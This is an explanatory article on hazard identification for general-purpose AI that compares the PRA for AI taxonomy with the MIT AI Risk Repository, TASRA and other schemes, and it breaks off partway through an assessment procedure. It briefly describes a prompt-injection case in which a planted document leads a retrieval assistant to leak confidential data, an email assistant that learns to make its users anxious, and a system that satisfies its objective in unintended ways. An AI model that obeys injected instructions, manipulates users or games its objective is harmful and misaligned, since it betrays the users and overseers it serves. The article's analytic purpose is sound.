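# Identifying the hazards of general-purpose AI with taxonomies of capabilities, knowledge, affordances and impacts

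## What is hazard identification, and why is it hard for general-purpose AI?

Hazard identification is the first step of a risk assessment, in which assessors find and describe the things that could lead to harm before estimating how likely and how severe that harm would be. Safety engineers developed their methods for this step on chemical plants, reactors and spacecraft, which have known purposes. A general-purpose AI system can do many different tasks, and people use it in ways its developer did not plan, so assessors cannot infer its hazards from a single known purpose.

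One response is to search for hazards with a taxonomy, an ordered set of categories that shows where to look. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) describe the most complete published method of this kind in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They call it PRA for AI, after the probabilistic risk assessment that the nuclear and aerospace industries use. Their taxonomy covers what a system can do, what it knows, what its surroundings let it do, and who or what it could ultimately harm.

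*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) recalls a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. A hazard is a property, condition or event that could lead to harm, in this case the snake. Harm is damage to people, society or the natural world, in this case the bite. Risk is a possible harm considered together with its likelihood and severity, so someone who opens the mailbox with a long stick faces the same hazard but much less risk. Hazard identification corresponds to checking the mailbox for dangers before anyone reaches in. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) likewise splits AI risk assessment into a stage that finds the hazards and a stage that evaluates their likelihood and severity.

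If anyone had asked the man that morning, he would have seen no risk in reaching into his mailbox. He might have accurately estimated the chance of cutting a finger on the lid, but he hadn't considered that there could be a snake inside, and estimating the lid's risk more carefully wouldn't have made him consider it.

The same thing happens in a formal assessment. Kaplan and Garrick treat risk as a list of answers to the questions of what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Each line of the list is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

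R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

An analyst can use the list to draw a curve showing the probability of at least a given level of damage. If the scenarios are mutually exclusive, leaving one out lowers the curve by that scenario's probability at every level of damage up to the amount it would cause. An omission always makes the system look safer, while errors in the probabilities of listed scenarios can go in either direction and may partly cancel.

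### Two ways of searching

In a top-down search, people go through a fixed list of categories in order and ask what could go wrong in each one. In scenario brainstorming, they have no fixed list and start by imagining how harm could come about. For example, a team brainstorming about an AI model that writes software will probably think of a criminal using it to make ransomware almost immediately. A team working through a list will also reach categories that don't suggest a scenario at first, such as the speed at which the model works, and has to consider each one until somebody thinks of a scenario or everyone agrees to move on.

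IEC 31010, the international standard on risk assessment techniques, covers both approaches; Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021) is an identical national edition. *Risk management* describes brainstorming as useful for new technology and for cases with little or no data, because it encourages imagination and needs little beyond the people in the room. But a team can hardly demonstrate that its brainstorm was comprehensive, which matters a great deal here. According to the standard, groups also produce fewer ideas than the same people working alone, because their ideas tend to converge, waiting for a turn to speak blocks ideas, and people think less hard in company. Any method that relies on perceptions is also open to availability bias, in which people overestimate the likelihood of something that has just happened. In scenario analysis, which is more elaborate, a group works through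 a possible future in detail. The standard notes little evidence that the long-term futures people explore this way are the ones that occur.

Checklists and taxonomies do better on breadth. A well-designed one puts the experience of many specialists into a form that non-experts can use, and it can prompt people to consider a broad range of issues. But categories also steer thinking, so people may overlook whatever falls between them, and a list covers only what somebody already knows or has imagined. Standards Malaysia's text therefore describes lists as having limited use in novel situations with no relevant history, which is a problem for applying them to AI. It adds that lists can encourage box-ticking. It also notes that general prompts usually draw out more creative thinking than specific ones, and that a very specific checklist is of little use outside the setting it was written for.

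Guide-word methods combine the structure of a list with some of the creativity of a brainstorm. The main example is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which engineers first developed for chemical processes. A team divides the plant into small elements and agrees on the design intent of each, for example that a pipe should carry coolant at a certain rate. The team then applies a short set of guide words to each parameter, such as flow. Here "no" means a blocked or empty pipe, "less" means a trickle, "reverse" means backflow, and "as well as" means that something else is mixed with the coolant. The team records the possible causes and consequences of each deviation that makes sense.

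HAZOP's guide words fit almost any parameter, yet each leads to a definite question, and the written record lets outsiders check what the team considered. The method takes time, needs detailed documentation, and can be tedious because the same issues keep coming up. Because the team looks for departures from the design intent, it will not easily notice harm from a system that works as intended. It can also focus on design details and miss wider or external issues. The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is a quicker variant that applies similar prompts to a whole system in a facilitated brainstorm, but a team can still miss hazards if its prompts or membership are too narrow.

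On the whole, the standards committee judges that a structured technique is likely to be more comprehensive than an unstructured workshop, and it advises using several techniques together. Only experiments that compare the methods can show how large the difference is.

### Why probabilistic risk assessment needs a complete list

Gaps in hazard identification matter most in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates the risk of a rare disaster by adding up the risk from each way it could happen. PRA gained prominence in aerospace during the Apollo programme, according to Wisakanto and colleagues. It then spread to nuclear power. By March 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission had recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident (Nuclear News, 2021).

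No such accidents had happened, so Rasmussen proposed calculating the figure from the parts instead of counting accidents. The team used fault trees, which trace a failure back to the combinations of component faults that could cause it, and event trees, which trace an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, forward to its possible outcomes. The Reactor Safety Study took three years and $3 million, according to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator.

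A risk estimate can be far too low if it omits a hazard. Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps, each of which fails once in a hundred demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in ten thousand demands. But suppose nobody considered floods, and flooding disables both pumps once in a thousand demands. The true rate of joint failure is then about eleven times the calculated rate, and better data on the pumps would not have revealed the error.

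The first task in Paté-Cornell's *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2025) is therefore to generate a set of failure scenarios as complete as current knowledge allows. The set consists of classes of scenario, because describing scenarios in more detail would produce too many to manage. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of "pipe break", which covers breaks of many kinds and sizes. Using classes makes completeness at least conceivable, because an analyst can hope to list every type of event that starts an accident, though not every possible break.

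Critics of Rasmussen's study thought that trying to list every scenario was hopeless, since the real list is infinite and any analysis is finite. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list is infinite, but rejected the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because a risk analysis of any alternative would have the same gap. They proposed adding a class called "other" for every scenario that the analysts had not thought of. Analysts could then give it a probability like any other class, starting from the evidence that nothing in it has happened yet. This makes the set logically complete, but doesn't help analysts find the scenarios they missed.

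In 1977 the regulator set up an outside group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged that fault trees and event trees cannot, even in principle, be complete. They argued that what matters is whether analysts can show with reasonable assurance that they have left out only small contributions to risk. They were unconvinced by the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and human-initiated accidents add almost nothing to the total. They still called the method sound and wanted the regulator to use it more.

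### Why AI systems are harder

Reactor analysts never had a complete list of hazards either. They had some grounds for arguing that the missing part was small, but most of those grounds are much weaker for general-purpose AI.

A reactor has a purpose and a range of conditions within which it should run. Khlaaf (2023) argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that general models have no such defined purpose or conditions, and that they have so many possible applications that evaluating their risks is intractable. Khlaaf proposes borrowing a method from automated driving, which is to describe the specific conditions in which the system should work properly and then assess the risks within that domain. This is sensible for a hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' notes, but a developer who releases the model to everyone has no single domain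 to describe. Wisakanto and colleagues make a related criticism of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough in a given context. They warn that assessors may choose a convenient boundary, narrower than the real or potential deployment, and so leave some of the risks out of the assessment.

Khlaaf also argues that a system can cause harm even when it meets its specification. A HAZOP team already has little to measure deviations against, because a general-purpose model has no single design intent. Many misuses of a capable model also involve no deviation, because the model does what its user asked.

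Assessors also can't estimate the risk of a general-purpose AI system by combining the failure rates of its parts. For an electricity grid, they can map the generators, lines, transformers and breakers, find or model how often each one fails, and combine the rates. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can divide a modern neural network into working parts in this way, despite much research on its internal mechanisms. Khlaaf describes another difficulty, which ordinary software shares. Engineers measure hardware failure rates from random malfunctions, but software failures are systematic, meaning that each has a definite cause and can be removed only by changing the design or something similar. A mean time between failures is therefore of little use in assessing them.

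The first nuclear plants had unfamiliar parts too, but Paté-Cornell notes that analysts could draw on experience with similar parts in the reactors of early US Navy submarines. The nearest equivalent for AI is experience with earlier models, but this is a less reliable guide because abilities change from one model to the next, and within a single system as developers retrain it or connect it to new tools. A system may even find failure paths by itself, for instance by satisfying its objective in a way that its designers did not expect. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the assessor's task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. Tests can prove that a model has an ability, but a failed attempt to elicit the ability does little to show that the model lacks it. The absence of any event in the "other" class so far is also weak evidence about a system that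 is a few weeks old.

The effects of general-purpose AI on society are also hard to assess. They pass through economic, legal and social systems that adapt in response, and apparently minor risks can build up or amplify on the way. With a reactor accident, by contrast, analysts know that the damage depends on how much radioactive material escapes, on the weather and on who is within reach, even though these may be hard to estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues consider assessment especially difficult inside the system and out in society, and easier in between, where the system meets its immediate surroundings.

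IEC 31010, in Standards Malaysia's text, says that conventional techniques might not be useful or meaningful for very novel and complex problems. For such problems, it advises accepting a partial understanding drawn from several techniques. The standard was not written with general-purpose AI in mind.

### Which unknowns a list can reach

A taxonomy helps more with some kinds of ignorance than with others. Wisakanto and colleagues sort AI risks into a Rumsfeld matrix, the four-cell grid of known and unknown unknowns, by whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it.

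| | Aware of the risk | Not aware of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Understood** | *Known knowns*: a system exploits a clearly defined reward in an unintended way that testers can reproduce | *Unknown knowns*: edge cases that people understand in theory but that current tests miss |
| **Not understood** | *Known unknowns*: a jump in abilities that people expect without knowing what form it will take | *Unknown unknowns*: a new failure from a combination of factors that nobody anticipated |

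They match each cell with methods such as deployment monitoring or scenario modelling, but leave open how much a list helps in each. The definitions suggest that a list should help most with unknown knowns, where somebody understands the risk but the team hasn't thought of it. In the rattlesnake example, the man knew nothing about the risk, but other people did, and a one-line warning would have been enough. A list adds nothing new to the known knowns, but it stops a busy team from forgetting them.

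For known unknowns, a taxonomy entry reminds assessors to consider something they don't yet understand. An assessor who reaches an entry on planning, for example, has to consider what the system might do if that ability improved sharply, even if nobody can say when or by how much it might improve. Assessors still need tests and modelling to understand the hazard.

Assessors mostly can't use a taxonomy to find unknown unknowns, because nobody can write an entry for a hazard that nobody has thought of. A broad entry may still prompt an assessor to think of a new hazard, which is a practical argument for general prompts over specific ones, but no assessor can count on it. For these hazards, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend repeating the assessment and adding an ample buffer to the risk estimate. IEC 31010 also recognises that an assessment will sometimes miss a risk, and says organisations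 should have a way to catch emerging risks and early warning signs afterwards.

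## What do the taxonomies list, and how do they divide the field?

Wisakanto and colleagues start their PRA for AI taxonomy with four broad categories and narrow them over five levels to individual hazards. The categories are capabilities, such as planning or using software tools; domain knowledge, in risky fields such as biology or computer security; affordances, meaning what the system's permissions, connections and other surroundings let it do; and impact domains, meaning the areas that the harm affects.

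Each category contains groups, and each group contains aspects, which are single characteristics such as autonomy. Each aspect contains clusters of related hazards.

| Level | Name | Example from domain knowledge | Example from impact domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL0 | Aspect category | Domain knowledge | Impact domain |
| TL1 | Aspect group | High-risk knowledge domain | Societal |
| TL2 | Aspect | Social sciences | Societal infrastructure and institutions |
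| TL3 | Hazard cluster | Psychology and cognitive science | Left for assessors to fill in |
| TL4 | AI hazard | AI-driven spear-phishing | AI-induced failure of the power grid |

Wisakanto and colleagues use spear-phishing, a scam in which a criminal tailors a deceptive message to one victim, to show how an assessor can add an entry. Phishing appears in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques, and an assessor can identify a new hazard by considering how an AI system might do it. Wisakanto and colleagues put this hazard in the psychology and cognitive science cluster, which fits best under the social sciences aspect. The cluster's name is odd, because the third level should hold groups of hazards and psychology is a field of knowledge.

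The top three levels are public. PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*, a page on the project's website, lists 10 groups and 61 aspects. The aspects appear below alphabetically within each group.

| Category | Group | Aspects |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (32) | Reasoning (8) | Deductive reasoning; frequency of learning; generative inferential reasoning; inductive reasoning; integrative cognitive orchestration; moral reasoning; pathfinding; recursion |
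| | Agency (6) | Autonomous data management; autonomous system extension; autonomy; meta-agency; persistence of intent; situational awareness |
| | General knowledge structure (8) | Agentic, conditional, descriptive, episodic, procedural and semantic knowledge; knowledge plasticity; world model richness |
| | Environment interaction (5) | Physical actuation; programmatic tool use; sensor understanding; socio-cultural actuation; world accessibility |
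| | Richness of engagement (5) | Capacity and resolution; cognitive offloading; multilinguality; multimodal engagement; psychosocial navigation |
| Domain knowledge (5) | High-risk knowledge domain (5) | Life and environmental sciences; physical sciences and engineering; public security and critical systems; social sciences; software and AI engineering |
| Affordance (6) | Operational affordance (6) | Access control; release process; resource access; speed and scale; system cybersecurity; tool accessibility |
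| Impact domain (18) | Individual (6) | Autonomy and agency; biological processes and homeostasis; bodily structure; economic and opportunities; privacy and security; psychological and cognitive |
| | Societal (6) | Collective autonomy and governance; collective psychology and epistemics; privacy and security standards; resource usage and distribution; social cohesion and cultural norms; societal infrastructure and institutions |
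| | Biosphere (6) | Biodiversity and ecosystem structure; ecological thresholds and resilience; ecosystem processes and life cycles; global biosphere dynamics; resource distribution and consumption patterns; species adaptation and ecosystem |

More than half of the aspects are capabilities, and the entries vary greatly in breadth. Life and environmental sciences is a single aspect that covers everything from crop diseases to engineered pandemics, and multilinguality is also a single aspect. People who work through a list tend to give each entry equal attention, though they don't have to. A team that spent an hour on each aspect would spend eight hours on kinds of reasoning and one on biology.

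Several names are also hard to interpret. Most assessors will roughly know what autonomy or tool accessibility means, but two teams could easily understand "meta-agency" or "integrative cognitive orchestration" differently and so look for different hazards under the same heading.

### Where harm starts and where it ends

Wisakanto and colleagues call capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances source aspects, because a chain of causes that leads to harm can start there. Impact domains are terminal aspects, where the chain ends. The published list has 43 source aspects and 18 terminal ones.

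They illustrate the distinction with an AI assistant that looks up answers in a store of documents. The source aspect is autonomous data management, since the assistant can add outside documents to the store by itself. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the assistant adds it to the store. When an employee later asks a routine question, the assistant retrieves the document, follows the instructions and forwards confidential data to an outsider. The harm is a breach of confidentiality, and the terminal aspect is individuals' privacy and security.

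An assessor can look for this hazard by starting from data management and asking what could go wrong when a system chooses what to store, or by starting from privacy and working backwards from how private data could get out. People are unlikely to think of the same things both ways. Someone who starts from privacy may think first of a model that repeats personal details from its training data, and may never consider planted documents.

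Terminal aspects probably help most with harms that people wouldn't think of by looking at capabilities. Few people who study a model's reasoning or its tools would think of harm to soil, for example. The list has six entries for the biosphere, and under ecosystem processes Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that someone could use AI to design a microbe to help crops, which then spreads out of control, displaces native organisms and disrupts the nutrient cycle.

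The list also separates hazards from harms at the terminal end. For example, a power grid failure is a hazard under societal infrastructure, and the harm is what happens to people during a long blackout.

### Why the categories overlap

Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately let their hazard categories overlap, so one hazard can appear in several. They argue that real risks cross boundaries, and that overlap improves coverage and makes interactions easier to analyse.

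Some of the categories overlap. Programmatic tool use is a capability and tool accessibility is an affordance, so a hazard involving a software tool could go under either. Privacy appears under both individuals and society. Wisakanto and colleagues place the destabilisation of financial markets under individuals' economic opportunities, though it would fit at least as well under societal infrastructure and institutions.

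Overlapping categories seem the right choice for finding hazards. If two entries lead to the same hazard, the team loses a few minutes, but it may never find a hazard that falls between two neat categories. Overlap causes more trouble once the team starts estimating. Kaplan and Garrick's curve requires mutually exclusive scenarios, and a team that records the same bank fraud under three aspects and adds up the results will count it three times. Assessors therefore have to merge duplicates before calculating totals, which can be hard when the descriptions differ.

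### The unfinished lower levels

Wisakanto and colleagues aim to be comprehensive only down to the level of aspects. They don't try to list every cluster and hazard in advance, because there are too many and the list would change as AI changes. Any hazards already in the lower levels are examples, and assessors must add others that suit the system they are assessing.

They recommend four places to look for additions. The first is hazard catalogues from fields with long experience of risk assessment, such as MITRE ATT&CK. The second is reports on AI in a particular sector, such as finance or biosecurity, which give more specific examples. The third is databases of AI risks and incidents, which list hazards that others have already recognised or suffered. The fourth is brainstorming, in which assessors come up with new hazards with experts and affected groups, or with a language model whose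 suggestions a person then sorts.

The lower levels combine a list with a brainstorm, so how well they work depends on who takes part. Two teams could scan the same 61 aspects and identify very different hazards, since the taxonomy guarantees at most that both considered the same headings.

Assessors may also have fewer examples to start from than the paper implies. Wisakanto and colleagues write that assessors can consult hazard clusters and individual hazards in the workbook, the spreadsheet they use for the assessment. But in August 2025, PRA for AI's release plan still listed both levels as upcoming, in a version that had been due in June. In February 2026, the web page that displays the taxonomy still listed examples as coming later.

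A larger gap is in how the taxonomy was derived. Wisakanto and colleagues say that it follows from first principles, by working out what any intelligent system needs in order to perceive, process, act in and affect its surroundings. Such a derivation would have the advantage of not depending on any particular technology, or on which risks people were discussing that year. They leave the details to a separate paper, *An Aspect-Oriented Taxonomy of AI Hazards*, which they listed as forthcoming in 2025 but which does not seem to have appeared. Without it, outsiders can't check why reasoning has eight parts and affordances six, or whether the same principles would have led someone else to a different list. The four top categories are plausible even without the derivation, but the claim that the 61 aspects below them cover the field rests for now on the judgement of Wisakanto and colleagues.

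### What an affordance is

The psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, whether helpful or harmful. A knee-high ledge affords sitting to an adult but not to a toddler, so the affordance depends on both the ledge and the person. Donald Norman later made the word popular among designers, who care most about the uses people can see in an object. For instance, people who see a flat metal plate on a door can tell that it is for pushing.

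Writers on AI apply the term "affordance" to AI systems instead of animals. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey et al., 2024) defines affordances as the resources and opportunities to influence the world that are available to a system, such as internet access. Wisakanto and colleagues' broader definition includes the system's inputs and configuration, as well as unintended access points.

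Three of their six affordances fit Gibson's meaning well. Tool accessibility, resource access, and speed and scale all describe what the system can reach or how much it can do. The other three (release process, access control and system cybersecurity) mostly determine which people can reach the system, and so what it affords them. The category therefore mixes opportunities for the system with opportunities for people, and an assessor should consider both under each entry.

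Suppose a model is very good at finding flaws in software. If it can only chat, it can point out a flaw in code that someone pastes in, but a person has to do the rest. If its developer lets it run programs and use the internet, it can test an attack on a live website. If a customer then runs ten thousand copies, they can test ten thousand websites at once. The model hasn't learned anything new. Its developer could also make it safer without retraining it, for example by confining it to an isolated copy of the customer's own code.

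Release is the hardest affordance for a developer to reverse. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compares models that people use through a developer's service with open-weight models, whose weights (learned parameters) anyone can download. A developer running the service can update its safety filters, watch for suspicious use, block a customer or shut the model down. The developer can do none of these things after people have downloaded the weights. Malicious users can switch off outside monitoring and train the model further to remove its safe behaviour.

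Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting that could matter for weapons. According to Zhang, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. An assessor who looked only at capability and knowledge would have given the two models nearly the same entries, even though OpenAI could withdraw the closed model after discovering a problem but could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b.

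Affordances also change faster than the rest of the list. A customer can connect a model to a payment system in an afternoon, months after the developer finished its assessment and possibly without the developer's knowledge. The accuracy of an affordance assessment therefore depends on its assumptions about what other people will connect the model to.

### The nine-step level tables

An entry such as "world model richness" is more useful to an assessor who knows how much of it the system has. Wisakanto and colleagues provide tables for capabilities and domain knowledge with nine levels, from almost nothing to far beyond human ability. The tables are meant partly to help assessors calibrate their judgement and partly to help them notice where gradual improvement makes a new kind of harm possible. The paper prints one capability table and one domain knowledge table.

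| Step | World model richness (a capability) | Public security and critical systems (domain knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No meaningful model of the world | Processes the data without understanding it |
| 2 | Weak predictions about the physical world | Sorts governments and threats into rough types |
| 3 | Predicts the direct results of its own outputs | Basic awareness, with little grasp of how things connect |
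| 4 | Detailed simulation across several fields | Applies standard procedures, but struggles with complex cases |
| 5 | Explores alternatives and long-term effects | Analyses complex global situations and weak points in infrastructure |
| 6 | Models what other intelligent agents believe and may do | Combines technical and political knowledge to forecast new threats |
| 7 | Accurately reflects the fundamental nature of reality | Invents new models of governance and security |
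| 8 | Extends to transcendent or alternate planes of existence | Understands the dynamics of multiple civilisations |
| 9 | Builds a complete world model that humans cannot access | Knows every relevant factor, beyond all human understanding |

Testers could observe most of the lower steps. They can ask a system to predict what a change to a program will do, or how a rival will respond to an offer, and then compare the prediction with what happens. Many forecasts of security threats can be checked the same way, but this takes longer.

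The top steps for world models are much harder to observe. A tester would need independent knowledge of the fundamental nature of reality to show that a system had reached step 7. In practice, the tester would see only very good predictions, which are also the evidence for earlier steps. Step 8 has no obvious test. Step 9 is inaccessible to humans by definition, so the best evidence would be a system that keeps making correct predictions for reasons nobody can follow. Even that evidence would be ambiguous, because researchers already struggle to explain how neural networks reach their answers.

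The top of the knowledge table is a little easier to test. People could read a new model of governance, though finding out whether it works might take decades. They could also find that a system forecasts better than every expert panel, but this would only show that its knowledge was superhuman, not that it was complete. Nobody can test a system's understanding of several civilisations, because only one is available to study.

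The steps also don't form a single scale. A system could be excellent at guessing what an opponent in a negotiation believes, which is step 6, but poor at simulating the physical world, which belongs to step 4. An assessor could then defend either a high or a low level. Wisakanto and colleagues stress that AI abilities are uneven, but a single level per aspect hides some of that unevenness.

The tables can still be helpful as prompts, because an assessor who reads about a system that models other agents may start to think about deception. But they are weak as measurements. About a third of the world-model scale describes things that nobody could confirm, which leaves fewer steps for telling real systems apart and would make a threshold such as "stop development at step 8" useless.

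### Dividing risks by cause and by effect

Most other taxonomies sort risks that people have already described. Suppose a fraudster uses a general-purpose model to phone thousands of people at once, telling each a different story. In the PRA for AI taxonomy, this scam involves at least four aspects: psychosocial navigation, social sciences, speed and scale, and individuals' economic opportunities. Other taxonomies classify it quite differently.

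The largest taxonomy is the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Risk Repository, which collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026, *The AI risk repository*). Slattery and colleagues started with existing classifications and changed the categories until the collected risks fitted. This is close to the opposite of deriving a taxonomy from first principles, and the categories depend on what earlier writers thought worth including.

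The 2024 preprint of *The AI Risk Repository* by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues explains why they needed two taxonomies. Some frameworks classified broad causes, such as people creating dangerous AI by mistake, and others classified narrower hazards or harms, such as misuse. Neither kind of category fit inside the other.

The causal taxonomy records who or what caused a risk (a human or an AI system), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Each of these also has an "other" option, so there are 27 possible combinations. The phone scam is human, intentional and after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven domains, which are:

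- unfair treatment of groups and toxic content
- loss of privacy and weak security
- false or misleading information
- deliberate misuse by people who want to cause harm
- problems in how people relate to AI, such as relying on it too much
- damage to society, the economy or the environment
- the safety of AI systems themselves, including their failures and limits

These contain 24 subdomains, and the scam belongs in the one for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

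With the causal taxonomy, a team can easily see whether it has considered only one kind of scenario, such as those involving a malicious user, and has left out accidents. But the taxonomy hides causes shared between humans and AI. If an employee relies on a model's bad advice because its answers sound confident, blaming only the human or only the AI leaves out part of the cause. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this, and 21% of the risks they coded have "other" as their cause. The journal article defines "other" to include risks that arise from interaction between humans and AI, but *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website, describes it only as some other or ambiguous reason.

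The domain taxonomy makes it easy to check whether an assessment has missed a well-known topic, and its shared definitions help people talk about the same thing. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used the taxonomy to define each risk for respondents. But the taxonomy gives an assessor little help in working out which risks a particular system poses. The list of 24 subdomains is the same for two very different models, and it doesn't connect a new capability to the harm it might cause.

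The domain taxonomy also mixes causes with effects, even though a separate taxonomy covers causes. Weapons development is a subdomain of misuse, while dangerous capabilities, including the ability to help with weapons, are a subdomain of system safety, so one scenario can belong to both. Like Wisakanto and colleagues, Slattery and colleagues allow this overlap in their domain taxonomy, but they permit only one value for each causal factor. They haven't yet tested whether people outside their team would classify new risks the same way.

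Some entries in the MIT taxonomy have no direct counterpart among the PRA for AI source aspects. One is competition between developers, which can push them to release unsafe systems. The source aspects describe the system and its deployment, so an assessor would probably consider this pressure only under "release process", if at all. Another is the welfare of AI systems. The PRA for AI impact domains cover individuals, society and the biosphere, and an AI system that could suffer does not fit easily into any of them.

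### Dividing risks by who is accountable

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, wanted a taxonomy that would cover every societal-scale harm from AI. They built it as a decision tree of questions about the people who create the technology. An assessor answers the questions in order and stops at the first "no".

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is a unified group mainly accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility |
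| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: wilful indifference |
| Are they mainly acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponisation |

If every answer is yes, the harm is type 6, state weaponisation. The tree covers every case because each question has a yes branch and a no branch, as in a well-built fault tree. The first question also covers cases that the others would miss, because questions about the creators' intentions make no sense if there is no group whose intentions count.

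This taxonomy adds the most with Type 1. Critch and Russell's real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes, though nobody had designed them to do so. Their fictional example is a network of automated companies that trade mainly with each other and gradually stop serving human needs. An assessor who examines one system at a time, aspect by aspect, could approve every company in that network.

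But as Critch and Russell point out, it is easy to make a taxonomy exhaustive. Sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every harm, but it would be useless. A taxonomy is useful only if it helps people find new risks or decide what to do about them. Their tree is useful for policy because negligence, crime and uncoordinated competition need different remedies. It is less useful for assessing a new model, because an assessor can fit any scenario into the six types but gets little help working out which scenarios the model makes possible.

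The emphasis on creators also suits general-purpose AI poorly. In the phone scam, the developer built the model for ordinary use and the fraudster rented it. An assessor who followed the questions literally would consider the developer's expectations and might choose type 3 or type 4, even though the fraudster clearly meant to steal. The tree works better if the assessor also counts people who adapt or deploy a system as its creators.

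### Dividing risks by origin, by harm and by attacker

IBM's AI risk atlas groups risks by origin so that developers can see which part of their work each one comes from. Its categories are training data, inference (the running of the model), outputs, non-technical causes and agentic behaviour. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) includes the atlas in a survey of taxonomies. Grouping risks by origin makes it easy to assign each one to someone who can fix it. The team that collects training data, for example, can read only the part on training data. The drawback is that all non-technical causes share one heading, however different they are.

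The classification framework of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, covers the whole use of a system instead. Its five dimensions are people and planet, economic context, data and input, the AI model, and task and output. These partly overlap with affordances and impact domains. The framework works best when the assessor knows how the system will be used, but a developer of a general-purpose model has to guess at much of the economic context and the tasks.

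Other taxonomies began as ways to label incidents. Golpayegani and colleagues describe a taxonomy of harms with 9 main categories and 69 subcategories, built on a repository of more than 2,200 media-reported incidents. Another, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates tangible from intangible harms, and harm that occurred from harm that could reasonably have occurred. Most of the harms in these taxonomies really happened, which is a great advantage. But because the taxonomies are based on reported incidents, they are weakest on harms that would be new and on slow changes that never become a news story.

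None of these divisions covers who might misuse a model. Zhang argues that developers often don't specify this when they test for misuse, which makes the results hard to interpret or compare. For example, an answer about growing a virus could help a beginner a lot without helping a specialist. Zhang proposes describing the attacker before testing by assigning a level to each of six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time.

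The conclusion of an assessment can depend on who the attacker is. In February 2026, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. That does not settle how much the model could help a lone amateur. The PRA for AI list has aspects for the system's knowledge and for access control, but none for the skills and resources of the people who get access, so an assessor has to specify those skills and resources when writing a scenario.

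Zhang's taxonomy covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offensive hacking, so it leaves out the phone scam. More fundamentally, an assessor who starts from attackers will not find hazards that have no attacker, such as a biased medical system or a trading crash. The taxonomy is best used to supplement a broader list.

### Where propensities fit

A propensity is what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. Two models with the same abilities and tools could differ greatly in how often they deceive users, and that difference would matter to anyone deciding which to deploy.

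The PRA for AI taxonomy has no category for propensities. Some of its capability aspects resemble them, especially moral reasoning and persistence of intent, and Wisakanto and colleagues mention hazards that arise from a system's propensities. But they put misalignment, a mismatch between the system's goals and those of its users or society, in a separate list of 26 propagation operators. These are ways a risk spreads or changes on its way to causing harm, such as small harms accumulating. The list also includes people deliberately giving a system harmful goals, people removing its guardrails, and attempts to correct a system's goals that introduce new problems.

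This is an odd place for it, because harm often starts with a bad goal. An assessor who goes through the source aspects will consider what the system could do with each ability, but no entry directly prompts the assessor to ask what the system would choose to do. The operators might prompt that question later, but the protocol that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend for a standard assessment doesn't include them.

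The MIT domain taxonomy handles this better. It has one subdomain for AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human ones, and another for systems with dangerous capabilities. The boundary is still blurred, since a system may use its dangerous capabilities to pursue those goals, but an assessor who works through the list will at least consider both. In Critch and Russell's tree, only people's intentions affect the classification. In one of their stories, an email assistant learns to make its users anxious because anxious users accept more of its suggestions. They classify this case as type 3, with other well-meant products that went wrong, and the tree has no separate heading for the assistant's learned tendency.

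There is a reasonable case for putting capabilities first. Propensities can change with a new instruction or a little more training, and anyone who has the weights can try to remove a model's desirable propensities. An open-weight model's capabilities may therefore be a safer guide to its hazards than its behavior in the developer's tests. The case is weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's servers and works for hours without supervision. The developer controls that model's training and most of its affordances, and much of the remaining risk depends on what the model tends to do when nobody is checking.

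## How does an assessor work through the taxonomy?

Wisakanto and colleagues provide an eight-step procedure for working through their taxonomy. They built it into their workbook, which has a log for assessors to fill in and reference tables to consult. Assessors repeat steps 3 to 8 until they have covered the taxonomy.

1. Describe the system and set the period that the assessment covers, such as one year.
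2. Choose how deep the assessment will go.
3. Take the next aspect, or the next group of aspects.
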